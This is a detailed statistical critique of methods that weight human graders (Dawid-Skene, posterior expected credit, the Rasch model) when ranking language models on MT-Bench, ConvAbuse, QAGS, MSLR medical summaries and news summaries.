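The first proposition of Bonagiri and colleagues, on the instability of majority vote, holds only for systems with a small enough gap between them. This condition is missing from the proposition. For such systems, much the same argument applies to posterior expected credit. Leaving out a grader changes the credit of the items that person graded, and a small change is enough to reorder two systems that are nearly tied.

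According to the second proposition, the ranking from posterior expected credit stabilises as the number of items grows. Under the same assumptions, majority vote also has this property for pass/fail grades with balanced grading. With unlimited items, any panel whose s is above f ranks the systems in their true order, so two such panels must agree. The propositions differ largely because one is applied to a finite evaluation and the other to an infinite one.

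The second proposition's further claim, that the scores converge, is false when systems differ in quality. In the first example, X's expected credit was 0.691 with all three graders. If one of the accurate graders leaves, X's credit falls to 0.683, even with unlimited items and exact knowledge of the remaining graders' error rates. Fewer grades leave more uncertainty about each item, so the credit stays closer to the overall average. The scores would match if every system had the same share of good outputs. The model assumes this by using one set of shares for all items, but the systems would then be equally good and there would be no order to find.

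## MT-Bench and two other large sets of grades

Nobody knows the true order of the systems when the grades come from real people. Bonagiri and colleagues ran the same three methods on four collections of human grades. In the three collections that contain thousands of grades each, weighting the graders changed no system's rank. MT-Bench is the most informative of these three. There, converting the original votes into grades seems to have affected the order more than the weighting did.

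### Six chat models and 65 graders

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the questions to six chat models and paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to judge the answers. Bonagiri and colleagues count 65 graders, probably because the data also include votes by some of the MT-Bench study's authors. Each model gave 160 responses, one to each part of each question, for a total of 960. Each response has seven grades on average, and graders were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses.

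| System | Majority vote | Hard Dawid-Skene | Posterior expected credit | Change from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.791 | 0.856 | 0.847 | +0.056 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.840 | +0.059 |
| Claude-v1 | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.778 | +0.035 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.478 | 0.619 | 0.622 | +0.144 |
| Alpaca-13B | 0.150 | 0.284 | 0.290 | +0.140 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.084 | 0.113 | 0.131 | +0.046 |

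Every score rises, Vicuna's by 0.144, but all three methods give the same order. The two Dawid-Skene variants differ by at most 0.018 because the fitted model gives one grade a probability close to 1 for most responses. The most probable grade has an average probability of about 0.94. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have nearly equal scores under all three methods. Under posterior expected credit, they differ by 0.007, or about one response in 160.

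The rankings did differ somewhat in stability. When Bonagiri and colleagues left out some of the graders, the standard deviation of a system's rank, averaged over the six systems, was 0.259 for majority vote, 0.223 for hard Dawid-Skene and 0.197 for posterior expected credit. They describe ten repetitions per configuration for their stability analysis. If they used ten here too, two neighbouring systems that swap places in a single repetition add 0.10 to the average, which is more than the 0.062 difference between majority vote and posterior expected credit. The results agree in direction with the simulations, but they are weak evidence.

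### Turning votes into grades

In the original study, Zheng and colleagues showed each person a question with answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous models and asked which was better, with a tie allowed. LMSYS (2023), the research group that released the data, describes these votes as pairwise preferences. Bonagiri and colleagues turned each of the 3,355 votes into two grades, one for each response, for a total of 6,710. They counted the preferred response as correct and the other as incorrect, or both as partly correct if the vote was a tie.

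A grade therefore depends on the opponent. One person may prefer an answer by Vicuna to LLaMA's, while another prefers GPT-4's to the same Vicuna answer. Their converted grades for Vicuna's answer conflict, although they may agree completely about all three answers. This must happen often, because with randomly drawn opponents, four in five pairs of grades for the same response come from different comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so the 160 question parts allow 2,400 possible comparisons, each of which received about 1.4 votes on average.

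The conversion creates some disagreement by itself, and the amount can be calculated. Suppose all graders rank the six answers to every question in the same order and never declare a tie. The best answer always wins and the worst always loses, but the third-best beats three of its five possible opponents. If it has seven grades against random opponents, all seven are the same only about 3% of the time. Over all six places, these graders would be "unanimous" on 41% of responses, and two grades of the same response would match 73% of the time.

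The observed figures are 16.6% and 53.0%, so people did disagree, but less than those numbers suggest. Zheng and colleagues found that two people judging the same pair of answers agreed 63% of the time on the first part of a question and 67% on the second. Without ties, they agreed 81% and 82% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues chose MT-Bench as their test of heavy disagreement, but some of that disagreement comes from their own conversion.

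The Dawid-Skene model has no information about opponents, so it attributes every unexpected grade to grader error. Someone who mostly compared a strong model with a weak one will look accurate, because the strong model's answer usually wins, while someone who mostly compared two strong models will look unreliable, because a good answer loses each time. With about 52 votes per person, such differences can easily arise by chance, so the weights partly favor people who happened to get easy comparisons.

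The model also treats the two grades from one vote as separate pieces of evidence, although each determines the other.

Majority voting has a different problem with these data. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude each have three clearly weaker opponents among their five. A response that beats those three and loses to both other strong models still wins 60% of its comparisons, so with enough votes majority voting counts it as correct. If the six models always finished in the same order and the graders always agreed, majority voting would tend towards scores of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, while a plain average of the grades would give 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

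This may be why the top three are so close together. Zheng and colleagues also report win rates for eight categories of question, without naming the judge. GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 in every category, by 12 percentage points on average, compared with one point under majority vote.

### Six ways to treat ties

Bonagiri and colleagues varied the treatment of ties to test whether their conversion matters. The table gives posterior expected credit for the top three systems.

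| Treatment of ties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0.5 (main analysis) | 0.847 | 0.840 | 0.778 |
| Dropped | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.795 |
| Counted as wins | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.869 |
| Counted as losses | 0.754 | 0.724 | 0.668 |
| Worth 0.25 | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.730 |
| Worth 0.75 | 0.888 | 0.887 | 0.826 |

The only change in the order of the six systems is that GPT-3.5 overtakes GPT-4 when ties count as wins. The paper concludes that its results are robust to how preferences become grades. But all six versions count a response as correct if it beats its opponent, so they do not address the main difficulty.

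In the tie tests, each system's scores with ties worth 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 lie on a straight line, to within rounding. The three versions therefore appear to share one fitted model and differ only in the points awarded for a partly correct response. The model's estimated shares, calculated from the slope, are about 49% correct, 19% partly correct and 32% incorrect.

Those shares are odd because the converted data contain exactly as many wins as losses, which makes the average of all 6,710 grades 0.50. Every grader gave as many top grades as bottom grades, so none could be lenient or strict overall. The six majority-vote scores average 0.505, but the six posterior expected credits average 0.585. If a model estimates that more responses are correct than incorrect in such data, it must also estimate that the graders were strict. The general rise in scores therefore corrects for strictness that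 the voting procedure made impossible.

The published estimates for individual graders fit this account. Bonagiri and colleagues list the ten people with the highest estimated accuracy, which runs from 0.742 to 0.821. Their leniency runs from 0.216 to 0.336 and their strictness from 0.308 to 0.388, and all ten have a higher strictness than leniency. The paper doesn't define these two measures. Leniency seems to be the probability of giving the top grade, averaged over the possible true grades, and strictness the same average for the bottom grade. If so, a perfect grader on a three-point scale would score one third on both, so a leniency of 0.3 doesn't mean that someone is too generous 30% of the time.

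### Ranking the votes directly

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches, needs no conversion into grades. It gives each system a strength θ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ of A − θ of B)).

Two equally strong systems each win half the time, and a system with a lead of 1 in strength wins 73% of the time. Because the formula uses both systems' strengths, a win over GPT-4 raises a system's estimated strength more than a win over LLaMA. The basic model counts every voter equally, but some versions also estimate each voter's ability.

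In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fitted it to the 3,355 human votes, and GPT-4 came first and Claude second. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same top two using only the 1,689 votes on the first part of each question. All three methods in Bonagiri and colleagues' comparison put GPT-3.5 second and Claude third. So analysing the votes as votes changed the order of these systems, but weighting the graders did not.

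Differences in opponents may not fully explain the discrepancy. When every system meets every other equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total wins, with a tie counted as half a win. If the pairings were nearly balanced, the discrepancy must come mostly from rounding each response to a single grade, or from the weights. Chance could also explain it if Claude and GPT-3.5 are close.

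GPT-4's first place is more secure. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader, and found that removing 92 votes (2.7%) puts Claude first. This data set was the most robust of the nine they examined, which included basketball and tennis results. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, GPT-4 stayed first in all 100 trials.

That robustness does not protect against a bias that many voters share, and the MT-Bench procedure may have introduced one. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's judgement of the two answers, Zheng and colleagues showed the person that judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. As a judge, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did. If the revised votes entered the data, some of the graders'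 errors are biased towards GPT-4's opinions, and the Dawid-Skene model would treat the resulting agreement between graders as accuracy.

Weighting can go wrong when it ignores part of the grading procedure, such as the order in which answers are shown. Liu and colleagues took 9,706 judgements by 20 language models on the same questions and estimated how strongly each judge responds to differences in quality. When their statistical model included only these sensitivities, Claude ranked first. When it also let each judge favour the answer shown first or second, GPT-4 ranked first, and the order of all six systems matched the one from the human votes.

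A judge with a strong preference for one position looks less sensitive to quality than it is. For answers of nearly equal quality, its estimated sensitivity is about 1 − D² times the true value, where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first one 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results does not correct this underestimate. Similarly, the opponents in the human data are a feature of the comparison that looks like a flaw in the grader.

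Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, corrected GPT-4's judgements on MT-Bench for answer position, answer length and a preference for models from the judge's own company. The corrected ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about one pair of models in ten changed order. Claude's answers had appeared second far more often than first, and LLaMA's first far more often than second, so a position preference would have affected the two models differently. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Katoch and colleagues do not compare their corrected ranking with the human votes, so the change in order does not by itself show that the corrected ranking is more accurate.

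### ConvAbuse and QAGS

The other two large collections each contain only two systems. ConvAbuse consists of conversations with two chatbots, E.L.I.Z.A. and CarbonBot, which eight people graded for abuse. QAGS consists of sentences from machine-written news summaries. For each sentence, three of 169 online workers judged whether the article supported it.

| Data set | System | Items | Majority vote | Hard Dawid-Skene | Posterior expected credit |
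|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | E.L.I.Z.A. | 2,547 | 0.154 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| ConvAbuse | CarbonBot | 347 | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| QAGS | Bottom-Up, on CNN/DailyMail articles | 714 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.722 |
| QAGS | BART, on XSum articles | 239 | 0.485 | 0.531 | 0.529 |

No order changes, and each method gives the same ranking for every subset of graders. Neither result is a demanding test, because the systems are so far apart that any sensible method would put them in the same order. If the items are independent, the majority-vote gap is at least ten standard errors in ConvAbuse and about seven in QAGS.

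Neither ranking probably measures the quality of the systems, either. Bonagiri and colleagues converted ConvAbuse's five-point scale so that 0 means ambiguous or no abuse, 1 means mild abuse and 2 means strong abuse. A higher score therefore means more abuse, so the top-ranked system is the one with the more abusive conversations. The abuse most likely comes from the users, since the data set was made for detecting abuse in conversations with chatbots. If so, the scores measure how people treated E.L.I.Z.A. and CarbonBot, not which chatbot is better.

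The graders were unanimous on 78.4% of the conversations, which is easier when most conversations contain no abuse. Their estimated accuracies still range from 0.519 to 0.799. The least accurate grader has a "strictness" of 0.745, by far the highest of the eight. The bottom grade here means no abuse, so this grader apparently tended to rate abusive conversations as harmless, which most people would call lenient.

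In QAGS, the two systems summarised different articles. Bottom-Up, a summariser, worked on CNN and Daily Mail stories, while BART, a language model, worked on a separate collection called XSum. Bottom-Up's higher score may mean that it invents less, or that its articles were easier to summarise faithfully. Giving more weight to some graders shrank the gap between their scores from 0.259 to 0.193, but it cannot show which explanation is right.

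The estimates behind those weights are somewhat doubtful. The ten highest accuracy estimates for QAGS workers are between 0.996 and 0.999, although the average worker gave only 17 grades. The workers disagreed on 34% of the sentences, yet Bonagiri and colleagues infer from the near-perfect values that there was little disagreement.

Luck could produce such a list. Two workers agreed on a sentence 77.1% of the time. If all 169 workers were equally accurate and erred independently, that rate of agreement would imply an accuracy of about 87%. A person who is right 87% of the time gets 17 out of 17 about 9% of the time, so we would expect about 15 of the 169 to have perfect records by chance.

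The prior, a small made-up count the model adds to each cell, is supposed to guard against this. Bonagiri and colleagues don't give its size, but it must be tiny given the estimates. Suppose a worker's 17 grades all match the inferred ones and divide evenly between supported and unsupported sentences. Adding one to each cell would give an accuracy of (8.5 + 1)/(8.5 + 2) = 0.90. An accuracy of 0.999 requires an added count of about 0.01. So the prior was too weak to moderate the high values, though it didn't create them. Among workers with perfect records, the differences between 0.996 and 0.999 would then mostly reflect how many grades each person gave.

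An accuracy of 0.999 corresponds to a weight of 6.9, compared with 1.9 for a worker who is right 87% of the time. In a data set with three grades per sentence, a worker with a short, perfect record can therefore outvote both of the others who judged the same sentence. The inferred grade then matches that worker's answer, which keeps the record perfect in the next round of the calculation.

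## Medical summaries: two graders and 39 items

The fourth collection, MSLR, is the only one in which weighting the graders changed the ranking. Five of the six systems change rank under posterior expected credit. But only two people graded these items, and each system's score is based on four to eight items. That is too little data to rank the systems, and two graders' disagreements alone cannot show which grader is more accurate.

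### Where the grades come from

Multi-document Summarization for Literature Review (MSLR) was a 2022 competition for programs that summarise medical research. In the part used here, each program received abstracts of the studies cited in a Cochrane review, which systematically surveys the evidence on one medical question, and had to write the review's conclusions. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) had people grade summaries from six systems (five competition entries and a baseline).

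Two graders with undergraduate training in biomedicine compared summaries with the conclusions the review's authors had written, answering eight questions about each summary. One asked whether the summary was fluent, and three asked whether it described the same patients, treatment and outcome as the original. The other four asked for the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim in each text. Together the graders covered 597 summaries, about 100 per system, but only 70 were set aside for both to grade.

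Bonagiri and colleagues kept only summaries with at least two graders and report 39, but do not explain the difference from 70. They averaged four of the answers (fluency, patients, treatment and outcome), each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and converted the average into a high, medium or low grade. A total of 6 to 8 points is high, 3 to 5 is medium and 0 to 2 is low. Two graders therefore count as disagreeing if they give a summary 5 and 6 points, but as agreeing if they give it 3 and 5.

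The two graders' final grades match on 27 of the 39 summaries, or 69%. Agreement on the separate questions varied widely, and averaging them hides much of that variation. Wang and colleagues found 87% agreement about fluency, 77% about the treatment, 56% about the patients and 36% about the outcome. Counting "yes" and "partially" as the same answer raises the outcome figure only to 44%.

The conversion also drops the questions about the direction and strength of the effect. A fluent summary that names the right patients, treatment and outcome gets the top grade even if it reports that an ineffective treatment works.

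### Five changed ranks

Bonagiri and colleagues identify the six systems only by codes.

| System | Items | Majority vote (rank) | Hard Dawid-Skene (rank) | Posterior expected credit (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNCH8M | 5 | 0.700 (2) | 0.900 (1) | 0.848 (1) |
| SPNXTA | 6 | 0.750 (1) | 0.833 (2) | 0.787 (2) |
| PX7SGV | 8 | 0.688 (3) | 0.688 (3=) | 0.691 (3) |
| JB6Z8F | 8 | 0.562 (5=) | 0.688 (3=) | 0.653 (4) |
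| AQ85CE | 4 | 0.625 (4) | 0.625 (5) | 0.625 (5) |
| 8FWF5T | 8 | 0.562 (5=) | 0.562 (6) | 0.547 (6) |

Five of the six ranks change, but the two rankings differ on only three of the 15 pairs of systems. VNCH8M and SPNXTA swap places at the top, JB6Z8F overtakes AQ85CE, and 8FWF5T drops to last only because its tie with JB6Z8F breaks. The tau-b between the two rankings is 0.69.

Multiplying each score by its number of items converts it to points, with one point for a high grade and half a point for a medium grade. The systems total 25 points under majority vote and 27.5 under hard Dawid-Skene. The net difference is only five half-point steps: two for VNCH8M, two for JB6Z8F and one for SPNXTA.

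One such step on one item moves a five-item system's score by 0.10, twice the gap between the top two systems under majority vote. If one of its medium grades became high, VNCH8M would score 0.80 and take first place without any model of the graders.

Posterior expected credit was also slightly less stable here. When Bonagiri and colleagues varied the set of graders, the standard deviation of a system's rank averaged 0.503 for both majority vote and hard Dawid-Skene, and 0.587 for posterior expected credit. With two graders, leaving one out means ranking the systems from the other's grades alone, so only two such rankings exist. The figures are consistent with two equally frequent rankings, since each standard deviation is about half the average range of a system's rank. That range is 1.000 for majority vote and 1.167 for posterior expected credit. Over six systems, the ranges add up to six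 and seven places, so the difference in stability amounts to one place for one system.

With only one grader, a majority vote is that grader's opinion, so this test compares methods of combining grades when there is nothing to combine. It gives no good reason to prefer majority vote, but it also doesn't support the paper's plain-language summary, where Bonagiri and colleagues list medical evidence review among the tests in which their rankings stayed consistent while majority-vote rankings often flipped.

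### Twelve ties

With two graders, every disagreement is a tie, so 12 of the 39 majority grades depended on the tie rule. Bonagiri and colleagues don't state the rule, but their list of the most ambiguous summaries gives a clue to it.

Five summaries on that list have high as their most probable grade, each with probability 0.743. Two are by VNCH8M, two by JB6Z8F and one by SPNXTA, which matches the five half-point steps exactly. The model's probability for an item depends only on who gave which grade, so almost certainly the same person graded all five high and the other graded them medium. The majority-vote scores imply that the tie rule made them medium, whereas the model rated them high.

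Majority vote would have produced exactly the same scores as hard Dawid-Skene if it had broken ties the same way. So in these data, estimating two confusion matrices had the same effect on the scores as breaking five ties differently.

The published scores fit a rule that takes the lower grade when the two graders disagree, which lowers the scores of systems with many disputed items. They also fit a rule that takes the grade of whichever grader comes first in the file, as some software does by default. That rule lets one grader decide every disputed item.

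The two graders disagreed on 12 of the 39 items. If the items are independent, a 95% interval for their disagreement rate runs from about 19% to 46%. Even at the low end, the choice of tie rule affects nearly one item in five, so an evaluator could conclude from this pool that the ranking of close systems will depend on the method.

The model's probabilities suggest much less doubt. The most probable grade for each item has a probability of at least 0.739, even for the 12 items on which the graders disagreed, and Bonagiri and colleagues count no items as highly ambiguous. They suggest that better estimates of ambiguity may be an advantage of their method on these data. But when two graders disagree, favouring one grader's opinion by odds of nearly three to one requires a source of information about which grader is more reliable.

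### How uncertain the scores are

Even if every grade were correct, we could learn little about a system from a handful of summaries. Bonagiri and colleagues include bootstrapped intervals in their method but omit them from their table of MSLR scores. We can calculate rough intervals from the scores. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the items divided by the square root of their number. The published totals limit the typical standard deviation within a system to between 0.2 and 0.5, and the intervals below use 0.3.

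| System | Items | Majority vote | One half-point step moves the score by | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNXTA | 6 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| VNCH8M | 5 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.44 to 0.96 |
| PX7SGV | 8 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.48 to 0.90 |
| AQ85CE | 4 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| JB6Z8F | 8 | 0.562 | 0.063 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| 8FWF5T | 8 | 0.562 | 0.063 | 0.35 to 0.77 |

Every interval contains 0.64, the average over all 39 items. The six scores are closer together than the scores of six equally good systems would usually be by chance. A chi-square statistic for their spread is about 2.3, and it would average 5 if the systems were equally good. These grades therefore contain no sign of a difference between the systems, though the systems may still differ.

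Bootstrapping the items would give slightly narrower intervals, but only because the bootstrap understates the standard error when there are so few items. With five items, it does so by about 11%. The intervals do not include uncertainty about the graders.

Two systems with eight items each would have to differ by about 0.30, almost a third of the scale, for the gap to be twice its standard error. A pool of this size can therefore distinguish a system that nearly always fails from one that nearly always succeeds. The largest gap here is also 0.30, between VNCH8M and 8FWF5T under posterior expected credit, but VNCH8M has only five items, so the standard error is about 0.17. That pair is also the most extreme of 15. The top two systems under majority vote would each need about 290 items to confirm the 0.05 gap between them.

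The systems also summarised partly different reviews. On the list of ambiguous summaries, four systems appear with the same review and others appear with reviews of their own. If JB6Z8F got harder reviews, that would also have lowered its score. Comparing systems only on reviews they share would remove this problem but leave even fewer items.

### Why two graders can't reveal the better one

More items would narrow the intervals but would not show which grader to believe, because two pass/fail graders give only the three independent frequencies mentioned earlier. The Dawid-Skene model has five unknowns: the share of good items and two error rates for each grader.

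*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of such models in medicine, gives the count for different numbers of observers.

| Graders | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

On the three-point scale of MSLR, two graders supply eight independent frequencies for 14 unknowns.

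An example makes the problem concrete. Dana and Eli each grade the same 100 items.

| | Eli passes | Eli fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana passes** | 40 | 20 |
| **Dana fails** | 10 | 30 |

If Dana is always right, 60 items are good, and Eli passes 67% of the good items and fails 75% of the bad ones. If Eli is always right, 50 items are good, and Dana passes 80% of the good items and fails 60% of the bad ones. Both accounts reproduce all four counts exactly, as do infinitely many accounts in which both graders make mistakes. Even a million items in the same proportions would fit all these accounts equally well. The correct ranking of the systems is the one from Dana's grades if Dana is always right, and the one from Eli's grades if Eli is.

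EM still returns a single answer, which depends on its starting values. Bonagiri and colleagues give both graders the same starting confusion matrix, so the model weights them equally in the first round. It divides each disputed item between pass and fail according to the estimated shares of good and bad items. Those shares come from the majority vote, where the tie rule has already decided every disputed item.

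If ties count as fails, the starting share of good items is 40%, and without added counts the calculation settles on an accuracy of about 81% for Dana and 83% for Eli. If ties count as passes, the starting share is 70%, and the accuracies are about 84% for Dana and 80% for Eli. The two solutions fit the grades equally well, and in both, the most probable grade for every disputed item is the one the tie rule picked. The tie rule therefore determines which grader gets the higher estimated accuracy, even though the grades are the same.

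For MSLR, the model estimates the two graders' accuracies at 0.794 and 0.652. One grader may really be that much better, but the grades are not enough to establish this, and the estimates depend partly on the starting point and the added counts. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that estimates may be unstable when there are very few graders. With only two, even unlimited data would not determine the accuracies.

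Outside information could show which grader is better. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe how analysts of imperfect medical tests supply such information as a prior, for example from earlier research showing that one test rarely gives false alarms. They insist that the choice of prior be solidly justified, since it may strongly influence the results. Bonagiri and colleagues use the same prior for both graders, so it contains no information about which is better.

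With a third grader, the data provide as many independent counts as the model has unknowns, but this doesn't guarantee useful estimates. Walter and Irwig fitted the model to three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The estimated rates at which the readers missed a thickened lung lining were 24%, 36% and 25%, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. The standard errors are large because only about 5% of the men had the condition. The second reader looks worst, but Walter and Irwig note that he may have used different criteria, or that the other two may have made the same mistakes.

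### A second group of items

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found conditions under which two graders are enough. They considered a new medical test and a standard one, both fallible, applied to the same people. If those people come from two groups with different rates of disease, and each test has the same error rates in both groups, each group supplies three independent frequencies. The resulting six frequencies match the six unknowns, which are the four error rates and the two rates of disease. On a three-point scale, two groups supply 16 frequencies for 16 unknowns.

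The earlier score equation shows why this works. A grader's expected pass rate is f + (s − f)q, where s and f are the pass rates for good and bad items and q is the share of good items. If s and f stay the same between the groups, then

change in pass rate = (s − f) × change in q.

Both graders grade the same items, so the change in q is the same for both. The grader whose pass rate changes more between the groups therefore has the larger s − f and is better at telling good items from bad.

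Suppose Dana and Eli grade a second group in which the share of good items is 30 percentage points lower. If Dana is always right, Dana's pass rate falls by 30 points and Eli's by 12.5. If Eli is always right, Eli's falls by 30 points and Dana's by 12. The two accounts fitted the first group equally well, but they give opposite predictions about whose pass rate falls more in the second.

The changes give only the ratio between the graders' values of s − f. Their agreement within each group supplies the rest. If their errors are independent given the true grade,

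P(both pass) − P(Dana passes) × P(Eli passes) = (s − f for Dana) × (s − f for Eli) × q(1 − q).

One such equation per group determines the shares and the error rates, except that there is a second solution in which pass and fail swap meanings. Hui and Walter rule out this solution by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. The rate of positive results was higher in the second group by 66.2 percentage points on the Mantoux test and 65.7 on the Tine, so the two tests were about equally informative. The full solution estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. A separate study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed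 tuberculosis found that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The method had therefore estimated these error rates nearly correctly from two imperfect tests, without an answer key. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the same idea to machine-learning classifiers.

In MSLR, the obvious groups are the six systems. They supply 48 independent frequencies for 24 unknowns, which is more than enough by count, but the method's conditions are hard to meet.

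The graders' error rates would have to be the same for every system, and they aren't if a grader favours one system's style. Grouping the summaries by medical topic instead would require the error rates to be the same for every topic, but some topics are probably harder to grade than others.

The groups must also differ clearly in quality. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when they don't. If we group the three systems with the highest majority-vote scores and compare them with the other three, the averages are 0.71 and 0.58. The gap is 0.14 before rounding, with a standard error of about 0.10, and sorting the systems by score exaggerates it. The same problem arose in *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a test for a parasitic disease in African livestock. The researchers had planned to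 use live animals and animals from abattoirs as the two groups, but the observed rates of disease were too similar, so they pooled the groups and relied on prior information about the tests.

Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two graders with similar training who follow the same instructions are more alike than those tests, and both may miss the same subtle mismatch between a summary and a review.

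Finally, the method can need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, estimates that it would take about 50,000 samples to measure, to within about five percentage points, how often the test detects infected animals. A trial for a rare disease is an extreme case, but 39 items would be too few even under far easier conditions.

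### What other people preferred

Wang and colleagues also collected separate human judgements on the same six systems. Five raters who knew biomedical language processing made 452 comparisons between pairs of summaries, each time choosing the one that better reflected the review's conclusions, or neither. Wang and colleagues ranked the systems for each rater, gave each system one point for every system ranked below it, and added up the points across raters, so that each rater counted equally.

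Those preferences might have shown whether majority vote or posterior expected credit came closer to an independent ranking if either paper had matched the system names that Wang and colleagues use to the codes that Bonagiri and colleagues use. The named rankings still show how much the order depends on what people judge.

| System | Fluency | Patients, treatment and outcome | Direction of effect | Preference between pairs |
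|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| BART (baseline) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The preference ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the ranking by fluency, 0.47 with the ranking by patients, treatment and outcome, and −0.07 with the ranking by direction of effect. Wang and colleagues add that the raters seemed to weigh these qualities differently, and that two raters' rankings were unrelated to most of the qualities. A model that estimates graders' accuracy would treat these differences in priorities as errors.

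The preference ranking is uncertain even though it rests on more than ten times as many judgements as there are MSLR items. Wang and colleagues resampled each rater's comparisons 10,000 times and compared the new rankings with the original using Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings. The average correlation was 0.716, lower than the 0.83 that would result from swapping first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth. They caution against reading any of their rankings as the true order.

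ITTC-2 is the clearest example of a system whose rank depends on the question. It came first for fluency and second in the preferences, but last for the direction of the effect (whether the treatment helped). Bonagiri and colleagues left that question out of the grades they built from these data, so stating the wrong direction would not count against a system under any of the three methods.

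## News summaries: correcting for severe graders

MSLR had too few grades to rank six systems. OpenAI's 2020 evaluation of news summaries has about 25,000 grades. Correcting them for differences between graders moved two models that had trailed on raw averages to the top. But the analysts fitted a separate statistical model to each system's grades, so the corrected scores may not be comparable across systems. The new ranking is therefore weak evidence that severe graders had distorted the old one.

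### The many-facet Rasch model

Examiners who mark essays differ in severity, and testing organisations often correct for this with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI systems. For each step up the grading scale, the model gives the logarithm of the odds that a grader chooses grade k over the grade just below it:

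log(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ(k).

Here θ is the quality of the output, and δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since a high score for coverage may be harder to earn than one for coherence. ρ is the grader's severity, and the threshold τ(k) sets how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k. All four are measured in logits, so one logit more severity lowers the odds as much as one logit less quality.

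Suppose a lenient grader (ρ = −1) and a severe one (ρ = 1) grade the same output from 1 to 3. The output's quality is 1, the criterion's difficulty is 0, and the thresholds are −1 for grade 2 and 1 for grade 3. For the lenient grader, the log-odds are 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 for a 2 over a 1, and 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 for a 3 over a 2. The three grades have relative weights of 1, e³ ≈ 20.1 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and dividing each weight by their total gives the grade's probability.

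| Grader | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 2.71 |
| Severe | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.00 |

The two averages differ by 0.71 even though the output is the same. An analyst who knows the graders' severities can recover the output's quality of 1 from either average.

The Rasch model only puts each person's grades on a common scale. It doesn't reduce the influence of graders who seem to make many errors, as a Dawid-Skene model does. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the standard version assumes all graders are equally consistent. A careless grader therefore counts as much as a careful one, unless the analyst uses a generalised version that also estimates consistency.

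Graders are also not penalized for disagreeing with each other. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) explains that people who differ in severity should give the same comment different grades, and that each person only needs to apply the scale consistently.

Given the graders' severities and thresholds, the equation's estimate of an output's quality depends only on who graded it, which criteria they used, and the total of their grades. If the lenient grader gives an output a 3 and the severe grader gives it a 1, the estimate is the same as if they had swapped grades. When the same people grade two outputs, the one with the higher total always gets the higher estimate, so correcting for severity can change the order only of outputs that different people graded.

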